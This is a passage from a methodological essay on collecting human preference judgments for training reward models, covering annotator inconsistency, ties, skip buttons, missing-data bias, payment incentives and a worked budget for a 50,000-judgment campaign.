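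With 100 people, the typical error is a little over six percentage points under either method. With 10,000, it would be about four points with forced choice and under one point with an "unsure" button, so large campaigns gain more from the button. This assumes that people who press it have the same tastes as those who don't. If their tastes differ, the button introduces its own bias.

### Whether annotators repeat themselves

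Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of missing preferences in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, some participants had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers started with 136 pairs of scores in which one participant had scored responses to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, then narrowed these to 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. These paired scores differed by 35 points on average.

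They then sorted the 44 cases into four categories. To do so, they considered the topic, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no preference behind the score | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
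| Constructed preference, formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, from confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The percentages cover only cases where people contradicted themselves, since the researchers left out repeats with similar scores. They acknowledge that the results cannot show how common non-attitudes are overall. The cases are also not all independent, because the three scores for "Hello" can form three pairs.

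The result also depends partly on how the researchers classified the cases. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they counted all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They describe the sorting as interpretive and say other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

The PRISM cases offer little support for Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that unreliable preferences are especially common in judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned pleasantries or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases involved values. Developers may still learn something from a constructed preference, because someone who scores a neutral answer at 87 and later at 54 may have good reasons for both scores.

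Some participants may also have had a good reason to change their score. PRISM showed up to four responses at once, so the same greeting might deserve 100 beside a rude reply and 50 beside a warmer one. This also makes it hard to interpret the paper's claim that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of similar pairs. An appendix counts more than 26,000 pairs with identical prompts, and many of these are probably different models' responses to one prompt, which people should be free to score differently.

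The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording. In 17 per cent of cases, an annotator's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

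Three pairs is a very small sample, and the rate varied from 5 per cent on a question about Goldman Sachs executives to 24 per cent on the reactor requests. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a difference in danger that the researcher did not.

Neither dataset tests preference annotation directly, because participants gave scores instead of choosing between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task. The ten-person experiment described earlier did repeat comparisons, and participants favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time.

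Organisers can gather better evidence by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and giving everyone at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the margin of error on their consistency is about 20 percentage points. Repeats are therefore more useful for finding the kinds of item on which many people change their answers than for judging individuals.

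### The harm labels that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of the prompts in *PluriHarms*. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

However, the researchers could not measure consistency on repeated items, because nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice. They used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and child harm, and kept a label only when all three agreed. For each annotator and theme, they then calculated

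$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of her ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But those prompts can differ a great deal in how harmful they are. Suppose one theme has five prompts about weapons, two of which ask how to build a weapon, and another has five harmless prompts about office work. Mia rates every weapons prompt 90 and every office prompt 10, so her ratio for weapons is zero. Omar gives 90 only to the two requests for building instructions and 10 to everything else, so his ratio for weapons is about 1.7.

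Omar might give the same ratings a month later, but the filter would remove him for drawing a distinction that Mia ignored. His average rating is 26 and hers is 50, so removing him would make the prompts look more harmful. The link between inconsistency and lenient ratings could therefore arise even if everyone had stable opinions.

In the paper's simulations, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and compared their majority labels with those from the full pool. Labels changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the pool and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, so some of the changes come from using a different half of the pool, whatever its quality. The researchers do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent.

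Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. Their repeated items are good evidence that some recorded scores are arbitrary. The 18.6 per cent figure is much weaker evidence and would be a poor reason to discard half a pool.

### What training does with weak preferences and ties

Developers often decide how to treat weak preferences after collecting the data. Anthropic's 2022 interface let crowdworkers show how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference, weighted the rest equally, and included no ties. Crowdworkers who chose the weakest setting had in effect skipped the comparison.

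Nakano and colleagues kept ties in their training data, treating each as a 50 per cent preference for each answer. Their contractors used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the researchers merged the two levels of preference on each side before training.

These decisions can change what the reward model learns. Suppose 100 people compare two responses. Forty-five clearly prefer A, 25 clearly prefer B, and 30 see little or no difference. If those 30 had to choose, 10 would pick A and 20 would pick B:

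| Treatment of the 30 | Share for A | Lead that the reward model learns for A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 64% | 0.59 |
| Count each as half a vote for each response | 60% | 0.41 |
| Force them to choose | 55% | 0.20 |

Leaving out the weak preferences nearly triples A's lead in this example, compared with forced choice. If the 30 had leaned towards A instead, leaving them out would have made much less difference. The developer cannot know which way they lean without recording their choices.

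Another approach is to predict ties as a separate outcome. The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1970. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

The parameter ν (nu) sets how readily people call a tie. When it is zero, ties are impossible and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the example, a d of 0.59 and a ν of 0.89 give the 45, 25 and 30 per cent.

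For a single pair, the Davidson model estimates the same score gap as leaving the ties out. The results can differ when one value of ν covers many items. With ν at 0.89, the probability of a tie is 31 per cent if the two scores are equal, 22 per cent if they are 2 apart, and 11 per cent if they are 4 apart. A tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and training on it moves them closer together.

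That inference can be misleading when the scores are for whole language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of votes between pairs of models, in which 30 to 40 per cent of the votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later votes 1 to 3 per cent more accurate. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy queries and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A weak model and a strong one can both answer an easy question, so a tie on it is weak evidence of how they compare on harder ones.

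A reward model scores individual responses, and two responses to an easy question may well be equally good, so the finding is a poor reason to remove ties from the reward model's training data. It does suggest that a single ν for all items is too simple. Developers could use a higher ν for easy and objective questions.

### When annotators overuse a flag

Annotators can also use a flag to avoid work. At the start of each comparison, Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to flag any question that made no sense or should not be answered. Flagging a question ended the comparison. Towards the end of the project, the researchers removed the flag because they felt contractors were using it too often.

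The paper does not report how often contractors used the flag, or how many flagged questions were unsuitable. A comparison took about 10 minutes, so flagging saved a lot of reading, but it didn't let contractors earn more because OpenAI paid them by the hour. The wording may have been part of the problem, since almost all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and contractors could reasonably disagree about which of them "should not be answered".

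Organisers who suspect that annotators overuse the flag can show a random sample of flagged items to a second annotator without mentioning the flag. If the second annotator usually flags them too, the prompts need attention. If she usually finds them easy to judge, the organisers should tighten the flag's wording or stop letting a flag end the task.

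## Skipping without giving a reason

Under free skipping, an annotator may decline any number of items without saying why. A skip records no judgment, unlike a tie, and reports no problem, unlike a flag. Supporters can claim four benefits for free skipping, each of which holds only under certain conditions: it prevents guesses, lets people leave items to others who know more, protects them from distressing content and takes almost no time. Skipping can also change the preferences that a dataset shows, even when every item ends up with a judgment.

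### How often people skip

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, let professional annotators skip any text they considered unusable, for any reason. The annotators wrote sentences that followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. Two versions of the task also gave them a second sentence similar to the text. In one, they could edit or delete that sentence, and they skipped about 2.5 per cent of texts. In the other, they had to write something true of one text but not of the other, which was impossible if the two were too alike, and they skipped about 10 per cent. The design of a task can therefore affect the skip rate as much as the quality of the texts does.

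In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), three professional translators marked errors in translated software documentation. Each had a separate set of 500 sentences. One skipped 6 sentences (1.2 per cent) and another skipped 20 (4 per cent). The paper mentions no skips by the third.

Few preference campaigns publish a skip rate. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, do so for an extension of the Toloka dataset from English to six more languages. Annotators rejected 245 of 2,450 comparisons, or 10 per cent, but the rate varied enormously by language:

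| Language | Comparisons | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,250 | 8 | 0.6% |
| Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Norwegian | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| French | 200 | 97 | 48.5% |
| Spanish | 200 | 114 | 57% |

The six added languages used translations of the same 20 prompts, so differences in topic cannot explain why Spanish lost more than half of its comparisons and Hindi lost none. The guidelines told annotators to reject a prompt that was unclear or needed specialist knowledge. They also had to reject a pair if checking the facts took more than 15 minutes, if either model refused to answer, or if they did not feel confident.

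Annotators should have rejected all ten response pairs for an unsuitable prompt. But every Spanish prompt kept at least one pair, and only one French prompt lost all ten. Most of the rejections in these two languages must have had another cause, such as the responses or inconsistent use of the rules. Mikhailov and colleagues do not report how often annotators rejected pairs for each reason. With 15 annotators for seven languages, one or two people's habits could account for much of the difference between languages.

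### Guesses, expertise and time

Skipping prevents guesses only when annotators know they are guessing. Someone who doesn't notice that a response recommends a dangerous dose may confidently choose it instead of skipping. Free skipping can also remove hesitant judgments, which still improved the reward model in OpenAI's summarisation project.

Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, rate the responses of Google's Gemini models. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, they could skip a prompt far outside their field, such as a niche question about cardiology. Google ended this in late 2024. Android Authority quotes the old rule, which told people without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip, and the new one, which tells them not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge.

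Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* explains that contractors must now rate the parts they understand and note that the subject is outside their field. One contractor objected that accuracy could fall because prompts would no longer go to people who knew more. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. All three outlets rely on reporting by TechCrunch, and none gives accuracy figures from before and after the change.

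The contractor's objection is sound if skipped prompts do reach experts. For example, software might pass a question about a medicine from one randomly chosen annotator to the next until somebody answers. If pharmacists make up 2 per cent of the pool and always answer, and one in ten of the others also answers, pharmacists supply about 17 per cent of the judgments, compared with 2 per cent if nobody could skip. That is a large improvement, but the other 83 per cent still come from people who should have skipped. Organisers would do better to identify medical prompts in advance and send them straight to pharmacists.

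In a trial round of Berger and colleagues' study, translators gave missing knowledge as the reason for six of their eight skips, even though all of them had expertise in information technology. Hiring specialists reduces the need to skip but does not eliminate it.

Skipping an item takes time because the annotator reads some of it first. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators read a slightly larger share of the prompt than of either response, so a person who skips has probably read most of the prompt. The average comparison in *PRIMEAPE* took 12 minutes. If an annotator spends two minutes on an item before skipping it, a skip rate of 10 per cent adds 13 seconds to each completed judgment, and a rate of 57 per cent adds about 2 minutes 40 seconds.

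Late skips waste much more time than early ones. An annotator may spend 15 minutes checking a claim, already longer than an average comparison takes, before finding out that it needs more time. Toloka's original instructions, as Butenko describes them, told people to skip tasks that would take over 30 minutes or that required university-level knowledge of a field. Organisers can avoid some of this waste by showing the topic and the length of the responses before the annotator starts.

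### Distressing content

Annotators need to be able to skip distressing items, whether or not skipping improves the data. Some don't know when they take the job what they will have to read. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reprints an investigation into the people who rate Google's AI. It opens with a technical writer in Texas whom a recruiter approached in 2024 about a job with a vague title. A vague title gives people little chance to decide in advance which subjects they would refuse.

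To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the worse of two. They warned workers that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Being able to switch protects people better than a skip button, because they can leave a whole type of work at once and still have something else to do.

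If a skip button is the only protection, an annotator usually has to see upsetting text before she can decline it. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that the right to reject examples does not remove the risk of exposure. If software passes each skipped item to someone else, free skipping increases the number of people who see it. When 60 per cent of the pool would skip an item, an average of 2.5 people open it, including the one who accepts it.

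A warning or a choice of topics before the item appears avoids this problem. Google kept something similar when it restricted skipping. According to Engadget, contractors may still skip harmful content that requires special consent forms, as well as prompts that are missing a lot of information. But agreeing to a category doesn't mean agreeing to every item in it, so people who agree to read about violence still need to be able to skip a particular description.

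Distress is also the best argument for not demanding a reason. A survivor of abuse should not have to tell an employer about it to skip a prompt on the subject. Skipping protects people with direct experience, but it also means losing their judgment on the items where it may matter most.

### When missing judgments distort the data

The harm from a missing judgment depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

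Judgments are "missing completely at random" when the skip is unrelated to the item or the answer. For example, an annotator might skip whatever is on her screen when her bus arrives. The campaign has less data, but the remaining judgments are representative.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because it covers skips that follow a pattern, provided that facts the organisers recorded explain the pattern. For instance, annotators might skip long items more often than short ones. The organisers can correct for the missing judgments if annotators who skip an item of a given length would have chosen the same way as those who judge one.

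If annotators skip 5 per cent of the 800 easy items in a campaign and 40 per cent of the 200 hard ones, 760 easy judgments and 120 hard ones remain. The share of hard items falls from 20 per cent of the campaign to 13.6 per cent of the data.

If people prefer a new model's response on 70 per cent of the easy items and 40 per cent of the hard ones, its true win rate is 64 per cent, but the collected judgments give 66. Counting each easy judgment 1.05 times and each hard one 1.67 times corrects this to 64. Weighting only partly helps a reward model, which still cannot learn from the 80 missing hard items.

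This correction requires a record of which items are hard. Shah and Zhou point out in *Double or Nothing* (2014) that people skip difficult questions more often, so skips help to identify them. Organisers can use this if several people see each item, because a single person's skip could reflect either a difficult item or a tired annotator.

Judgments are "missing not at random" when skipping depends on the answer the annotator would have given, even after the organisers account for everything they recorded. This can happen when organisers pass skipped items on until someone accepts them. Doing so restores the hard items' share to 20 per cent, but every answer then comes from an annotator who was willing to label the item.

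Suppose a user asks for help to read a partner's private messages, and one response helps while the other refuses. Sixty per cent of the pool would skip the item because the request disturbs them, and 90 per cent of those people favour the refusal. The rest of the pool is evenly divided. Support for the refusal across the whole pool is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

However, only the willing 40 per cent answer, so 50 per cent of the recorded judgments favour the refusal. A reward model trained on them would learn no preference between the responses, while the whole pool's views imply a lead of 1.05 for the refusal. Collecting ten judgments per item instead of one would not help, because the same kinds of people would skip each time. The dataset also looks complete, since every item has a judgment.

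A log of skips at least shows how large the distortion could be. If the organisers know only that 60 per cent skip and that the others split evenly, support for the refusal could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if everyone who skipped prefers the helpful response, to 80 per cent, if they all prefer the refusal. The width of this range always equals the skip rate. A rate of 2.5 per cent can therefore change an average only slightly, while the 57 per cent rate in the Spanish part of *PRIMEAPE* leaves the pool's preferences largely uncertain.

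The overall skip rate can be low even when the rate on one subject is high. If requests about spying on a partner make up 1 per cent of a campaign and annotators skip 60 per cent of them, those skips add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Organisers should therefore calculate skip rates separately for each topic and each group of annotators.

Organisers cannot tell from the judgments alone whether people's preferences affect which items they skip, but they can find out with an experiment. On items unlikely to upset anyone, they could remove the skip button for a randomly chosen half of the annotators. If the two halves make similar choices, skipping probably does little harm on those items. Forcing people to judge distressing items for a test would be wrong, so organisers could instead invite anyone who skips one to answer a single general question, such as whether a chatbot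 should help with requests of this kind.

Some gaps in the data are deliberate. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* had to reject any pair in which a model refused, so the data cannot show when people prefer a refusal. They rated 94.6 per cent of the remaining pairs a tie on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the dataset is not a comprehensive safety benchmark, and using it to choose between a cautious model and a permissive one would be a misuse.

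### Whether to ask why

Berger and colleagues required translators to give a reason for every skip, choosing from "Source Incomprehensible", "Source Ambiguous", "Missing Knowledge" and "Other". In the trial, all three translators worked on the same 50 sentences. The first skipped seven, six for missing knowledge and one for an ambiguous source. The second skipped one sentence as incomprehensible.

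According to the paper's totals, removing every sentence that anyone had skipped left 43, so the second translator's sentence must have been one of the first translator's seven. The first translator never chose "incomprehensible", so the two professionals gave different reasons for skipping the same sentence. One blamed the text, and the other perhaps blamed a gap in knowledge. This is only one sentence, but it shows why organisers should not assume that a single reason identifies the real problem.

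The first translator's skip rate fell from 14 per cent in the trial to 1.2 per cent in the main round, while the second's rose from 2 to 4 per cent. Between the rounds, the researchers discussed the trial results with the translators, which may have changed what the translators considered a good reason to skip, although the two rounds also used different sentences.

Organisers have three main ways to handle reasons:

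| | Effort | Candour | What the organisers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | One click | Nobody has to invent an excuse | Which items and people have high skip rates |
| Optional comment | One click, plus typing for those who comment | People who comment may differ from the rest | Problems that nobody expected, in the annotators' own words |
| Short menu | Two clicks | Some people pick the least embarrassing reason | A rough share for each cause, and where to send the item next |

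Letting annotators skip without giving a reason works well when the defects are visible in the text. Bowman and colleagues could report that skipped texts were mostly broken sentences or inaccessible technical language, because readers can see those problems for themselves. But researchers can't tell from an item whether the annotator who skipped it was tired, upset or not knowledgeable enough to label it.

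Optional comments can mislead organisers who count them to learn why people skip. Suppose that 50 of 100 skips come from missing knowledge, 30 from tiredness and 20 from distress. If annotators comment on 60 per cent of the skips caused by missing knowledge and only 10 per cent of the others, missing knowledge accounts for 30 of the 35 comments. The organisers would conclude that it causes 86 per cent of skips, although it causes half.

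Requiring annotators to choose a reason from a menu avoids this gap but gives them a motive to hide the real one. An annotator who doesn't want to look ignorant might call a prompt ambiguous when she doesn't understand it, and is more likely to if she thinks admitting ignorance will lose her future work. Six of the eight reasons in the translation trial were admissions of missing knowledge, so people can be candid, at least among a few professionals hired for a short project.

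For most campaigns, the best choice is a short menu of reasons for skipping that includes "prefer not to say". Selecting a reason takes a few seconds, which is little compared with a 12-minute comparison. The other options should separate causes that call for different responses, such as a lack of knowledge, a broken item and unwelcome content. Annotators can still skip without giving a reason, and when they do give one, the organisers can act on it, for example by sending a medical question to a pharmacist instead of to the next person in the queue.

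### How pay changes the decision to skip

Under per-item pay, an annotator who has read both responses earns nothing if she skips and the full fee if she guesses, so the skip button does little to prevent guessing. Per-item pay also rewards people who skip long items before reading them. Suppose every item pays $2, and half take 4 minutes while the rest take 12. An annotator who judges them all earns $15 an hour. If she skips the long ones, taking 15 seconds to spot and skip each, she earns about $28. The long items then go to people who are less concerned about money or haven't noticed that skipping pays more. Paying more for longer items removes most of this incentive.

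An annotator paid by the hour earns the same whether she judges, guesses or skips. She has no financial reason to guess, but none to persevere with a tedious item either. The organisers also pay for the time spent on skips. At *PRIMEAPE*'s average pay of $25 an hour, a 12-minute comparison costs $5, and a skip after 15 minutes of checking facts costs $6.25. OpenAI paid its WebGPT contractors by the hour and still felt they flagged too many questions.

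A compromise is to pay annotators for each item they label and a smaller amount for each item they skip. At $15 an hour, 20 seconds spent reading a prompt is worth about 8 cents. But someone who skipped an item every two seconds would collect more than $140 an hour at that rate, so the organisers would have to limit the number of paid skips.

Shah and Zhou designed a payment scheme that makes it profitable to skip when in doubt. The organisers choose a threshold T and want people to answer only if they are more than T sure. They hide G test questions among the ordinary ones and set a maximum payment M. A worker who answers any test question wrongly gets nothing beyond the guaranteed minimum. Otherwise, the payment above that minimum is

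$$M \times T^{s}$$

where s is the number of test questions she skipped. In their example, T is one half, there are three test questions and the maximum is 80 cents. The reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer and drops to zero after any mistake.

The incentive works because each correct answer divides the payment by T. If a worker is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected payment by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. She therefore gains by answering if p is above T and loses if it is below. She doesn't know which questions are tests, so the same reasoning applies to every question.

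When annotators choose between two responses, the threshold T must be above one half, because random guesses are right half the time. With T at 0.75 and the same 80-cent maximum, the reward would start at about 34 cents and grow by a third with each correct answer. Answering would raise the expected payment by 20 per cent for an annotator who is 90 per cent sure, and lower it by the same percentage for one who is 60 per cent sure.

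Shah and Zhou prove that only this scheme meets two modest requirements, though losing everything for one mistake seems harsh. The scheme must reward people for skipping exactly when their confidence is below T, and it must pay the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong.

In the proof, a worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same payment from answering as from skipping. A worker who gets one test question wrong and skips the others earns only the minimum. If she had instead answered a second question with confidence T, her expected payment would also have to be the minimum. Since no payment can be lower than that, she must earn only the minimum even if the second answer is right. Repeating this step shows that one wrong answer always reduces the payment to the minimum.

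The scheme also pays little to people who click at random. On three questions with two options each, a random clicker would expect 10 of the 80 cents, compared with 40 cents if the organisers added up a reward for each correct answer. When T is 0.75, someone who skips everything does better because she keeps the starting 34 cents, but with ten test questions that starting amount falls to about 5 cents.

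Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on nine MTurk tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription, with 35 workers per task in each condition. Workers under the scheme made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who could not skip and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. The total cost was similar or lower. Majority votes of 3 to 11 workers were also usually more accurate under the scheme, even though some workers had skipped. But the experiment introduced the skip button and the new payment together, so it does not isolate the button's effect. The researchers call the results preliminary.

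The payment method requires questions with one correct answer, which limits its use for preferences. On a matter of taste, the answer key is somebody's opinion. Annotators who like detailed responses but suspect that the key favours short ones would earn most by skipping those items or choosing the answer they expect to match the key. The method would then cause skipping that depends on a person's preferences. Organisers should restrict it to items with checkable answers, such as calculations.

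It also makes a careful person's bonus depend heavily on luck, since even careful people will often miss one of ten test questions. Shah and Zhou argue that luck evens out because a typical crowdsourcing task takes a few minutes and people do many in a day. Preference comparisons can take much longer. If one item in ten is a test question and each item takes 12 minutes, ten test questions cover 20 hours of work, and the annotator could lose the whole bonus for those hours by missing one.

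## A worked design for 50,000 judgments

A developer wants 50,000 judgments on everyday requests, partly to train a reward model and partly to learn what its annotators prefer. It has 40,000 items, of which 30,000 will get one judgment each and 10,000 will get two, from different people. Any adult who reads the language may join, nobody may give more than 200 judgments, and anyone may skip an item without giving a reason.

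Every input to the budget is an assumption:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of offered items that annotators skip | 5% |
| Time to judge an item | 3 minutes |
| Time to read and skip an item | 1 minute |
| Onboarding (instructions and practice) | 20 minutes a person |
| Pay, including onboarding and skips | $15 an hour |
| Share of variance between annotators, ρ | 0.02 |

If annotators judge 95 of every 100 items they see, the software has to show items about 52,600 times (50,000/0.95) to collect 50,000 judgments. Judging takes 2,500 hours, and the 2,600 skips take another 44 hours.

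Some of these inputs could be badly wrong. *DialFork* (2026), a study of errors in conversational agents, allowed 2.5 minutes for each conversation that its volunteers checked, but comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* took 12 minutes on average. At that pace, 50,000 judgments would take 10,000 hours. The organisers may also have to discard some judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks and other problems. If the campaign lost the same share, it would need to collect about 59,200 judgments to keep 50,000.

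### Many annotators or few

The campaign needs about 833 people if each makes 60 judgments, or only 50 if each makes 1,000, though the organisers would then have to drop the cap. The table also includes a pool where everyone reaches the cap, and an uneven pool where 150 people reach it and 800 others stop after 25 judgments. The last column applies the design effect.

| Judgments per person | People | Onboarding | All paid hours | Pay | Effective sample size |
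|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 833 | 278 hours | 2,822 | $42,300 | about 22,900 |
| 200 | 250 | 83 hours | 2,627 | $39,400 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 17 hours | 2,561 | $38,400 | about 2,400 |
| 25 or 200 | 950 | 317 hours | 2,861 | $42,900 | about 14,000 |

Excluding staff time, the pool of 833 costs 10 per cent more than the pool of 50 and gives nearly ten times the effective sample. If a member of staff paid $40 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each annotator's work, the larger pool costs $59,000 in total and the smaller one $39,400. The larger pool is still good value for a developer who wants to know what people prefer. If most items have a correct answer, ρ is close to zero and the pool of 50 is the better choice.

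Projects have used both large pools with light workloads and small pools with heavy ones. For *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021), 4,091 workers on Toloka's platform judged which of two faces looked older. They made 250,000 comparisons in six hours, about 61 each, though each comparison took only a few seconds. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a project on public space, 18 participants made 42,235 pairwise image comparisons, about 2,350 each. Preference campaigns with large pools have mostly had moderate workloads. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 225 judgments per person for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2.

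An open pool will probably look more like the uneven row than the even ones. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments, with a mean of 113.7 annotations each and a median of 27.5. Some recruits also leave or fail before they contribute anything. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) reports a crowdsourcing job that 711 workers started and 555 completed acceptably. At that rate, about 1,070 people would need to start for 833 to contribute, which could add 78 hours of onboarding.

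A cap also slows a campaign because, as Riley and colleagues point out, the fastest annotators reach it. The organisers then have to keep recruiting until every item is done.

### How the choices interfere with one another

**A cap leaves less evidence about each annotator.** Suppose the organisers add one test question for every ten real items, which adds 250 hours of work. Someone who judges 60 items answers six test questions. If the organisers allow one mistake, they will remove about 3 per cent of careful annotators (those who get 95 per cent of test questions right) and let through 11 per cent of random clickers. Someone who judges 1,000 items answers 100 test questions, enough to separate the two groups almost perfectly.

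The overlap helps only a little. Two-fifths of all judgments are on shared items, so of a person's 60 judgments, only about 24 are on items that someone else also judged, compared with about 400 for a person in the pool of 50. The 833 people also form nearly 350,000 possible pairs but have only 10,000 shared items, so most pairs have no item in common.

One answer is to raise the cap in stages. Everyone starts with a cap of 20, and the software raises it to 200 if it finds no warning signs, such as impossibly fast answers. This limits the damage a careless newcomer can do without relying on a short test to identify good annotators.

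**Skips break up planned overlap.** If the software assigned two annotators to each shared item in advance and never replaced them, both would answer on 90 per cent of items. On a subject that 60 per cent of people skip, both would answer on only 16 per cent, so measured agreement would hardly cover that subject. Annotators who leave cause the same problem. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), on online gender-based violence, aimed for 8,000 posts in each of three languages, with three experts labelling a fifth of them. The organisers gave some posts to extra annotators in case people left, but still missed the target. An open campaign should therefore decide which items need two judgments without assigning them to particular annotators.

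**An open pool makes the cap easy to evade.** Suppose ten people run ten accounts each and judge 200 items, the maximum, on every account, while 500 honest annotators judge 60 items each. The records would show 600 people within the cap, which implies an effective sample of about 15,200. The true effective sample is about 2,800, because ten people supplied 20,000 of the judgments.

The software should enforce the limit, because an instruction is not enough even for honest accounts. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) had to exclude a tenth of its annotators afterwards, some because they had submitted several tasks against the instructions and others because they were not native speakers. The organisers also need to check that each account belongs to a different person, for example by requiring a separate payment account for each or using a recruitment platform that verifies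 identity. Anyone willing to prove who they are can still join, but the requirement will put off some people.

**A limit on the number of skips can undo a policy of free skipping.** *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* blocked workers who skipped more than ten pages of tasks. In the worked campaign, an ordinary annotator with a 5 per cent skip rate would skip between ten and eleven items on average before reaching 200 judgments, so blocking people after ten skipped items would remove nearly half of them before that point. It is better to look at the skip rate, and to ask someone who skips a third of her items what is wrong before taking action.

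**Items that people keep skipping need a stopping rule.** Skipped items return to the queue, so unwanted items accumulate and people who join late see an unusually unpleasant selection. A simple rule is to withdraw an item after three people have skipped it. If every item had a 5 per cent skip rate, chance alone would withdraw fewer than ten of the 40,000, so a withdrawn item is nearly always worth reviewing.

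Among items that 60 per cent of people skip, the rule withdraws about 22 per cent of those that need one judgment and 48 per cent of the shared items, which need two and so must be offered to more people. The organisers should therefore compare the topics of the completed shared items with the original plan before they publish an agreement rate.

### How the software assigns items

The following procedure deals with most of these problems:

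1. Before the launch, remove prompts that contain personal details or garbled text that no user typed. Pick 10,000 items at random within each subject for double annotation, and don't tell annotators which they are.
2. When an annotator asks for work, check that she is below the cap. Rule out every item that she has already judged or skipped.
3. Draw from the shared items with a probability of 40 per cent and from the others with a probability of 60 per cent. Choose at random within each group.
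4. Place the two responses left and right at random. For a second judgment, reverse the order that the first annotator saw.
5. Reserve the item for 30 minutes, then release it if she has not answered.
6. If she judges the item, record the answer and close the item once it has all the judgments it needs.
7. If she skips it, record the skip and offer the item to somebody else. After the third skip, withdraw it and have a member of staff read it.

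Random order matters because people leave early. In *Hotter and Colder*, tasks later in the sequence received fewer annotations, and the researchers recommend shuffling. Grouping items instead makes sense when each type has its own rules to learn. *DialFork*, for example, gave most volunteers conversations that followed a single workflow so that they could get to know it. With everyday requests, grouping would mean that a few people's tastes determine the judgments on a whole subject.

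The 40 per cent in step 3 matches the share of judgments that fall on shared items, so everyone contributes to the overlap from the first day. If the software left the second judgments until the end, only late joiners would give them, and a change in the pool of annotators would look like disagreement. With 10,000 shared items, the margin of error on the overall agreement rate is about 1 percentage point. A campaign that needed only this rate could use 2,000 shared items, but 10,000 allow separate rates for, say, 20 subjects, each with a margin of about 4 points.

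Reversing the positions in step 4 stops two people who both click on the left from appearing to agree. Random positions also provide a check on attention without extra judgments. Across 50,000 judgments, the left response should win very close to half the time, and a share of 52 per cent would be hard to explain by chance.

The interface should let people undo a skip. In the reading experiment by de Langis and colleagues, participants could not go back, so anyone who accidentally moved on skipped the trial. Accidental skips would inflate the skip rate and make some items look unpopular.

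The organisers can release the items in five batches of 10,000 and allow each person 40 judgments per batch. This keeps the total limit at 200 but stops early joiners from using their whole allowance before anyone notices a flaw in the instructions. *Context Does Matter* (2024), a study of crowdsourced labels for dialogue systems, also limited workers to ten tasks per batch, in its case to reduce the effect of learning on their answers.

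### Pilot runs

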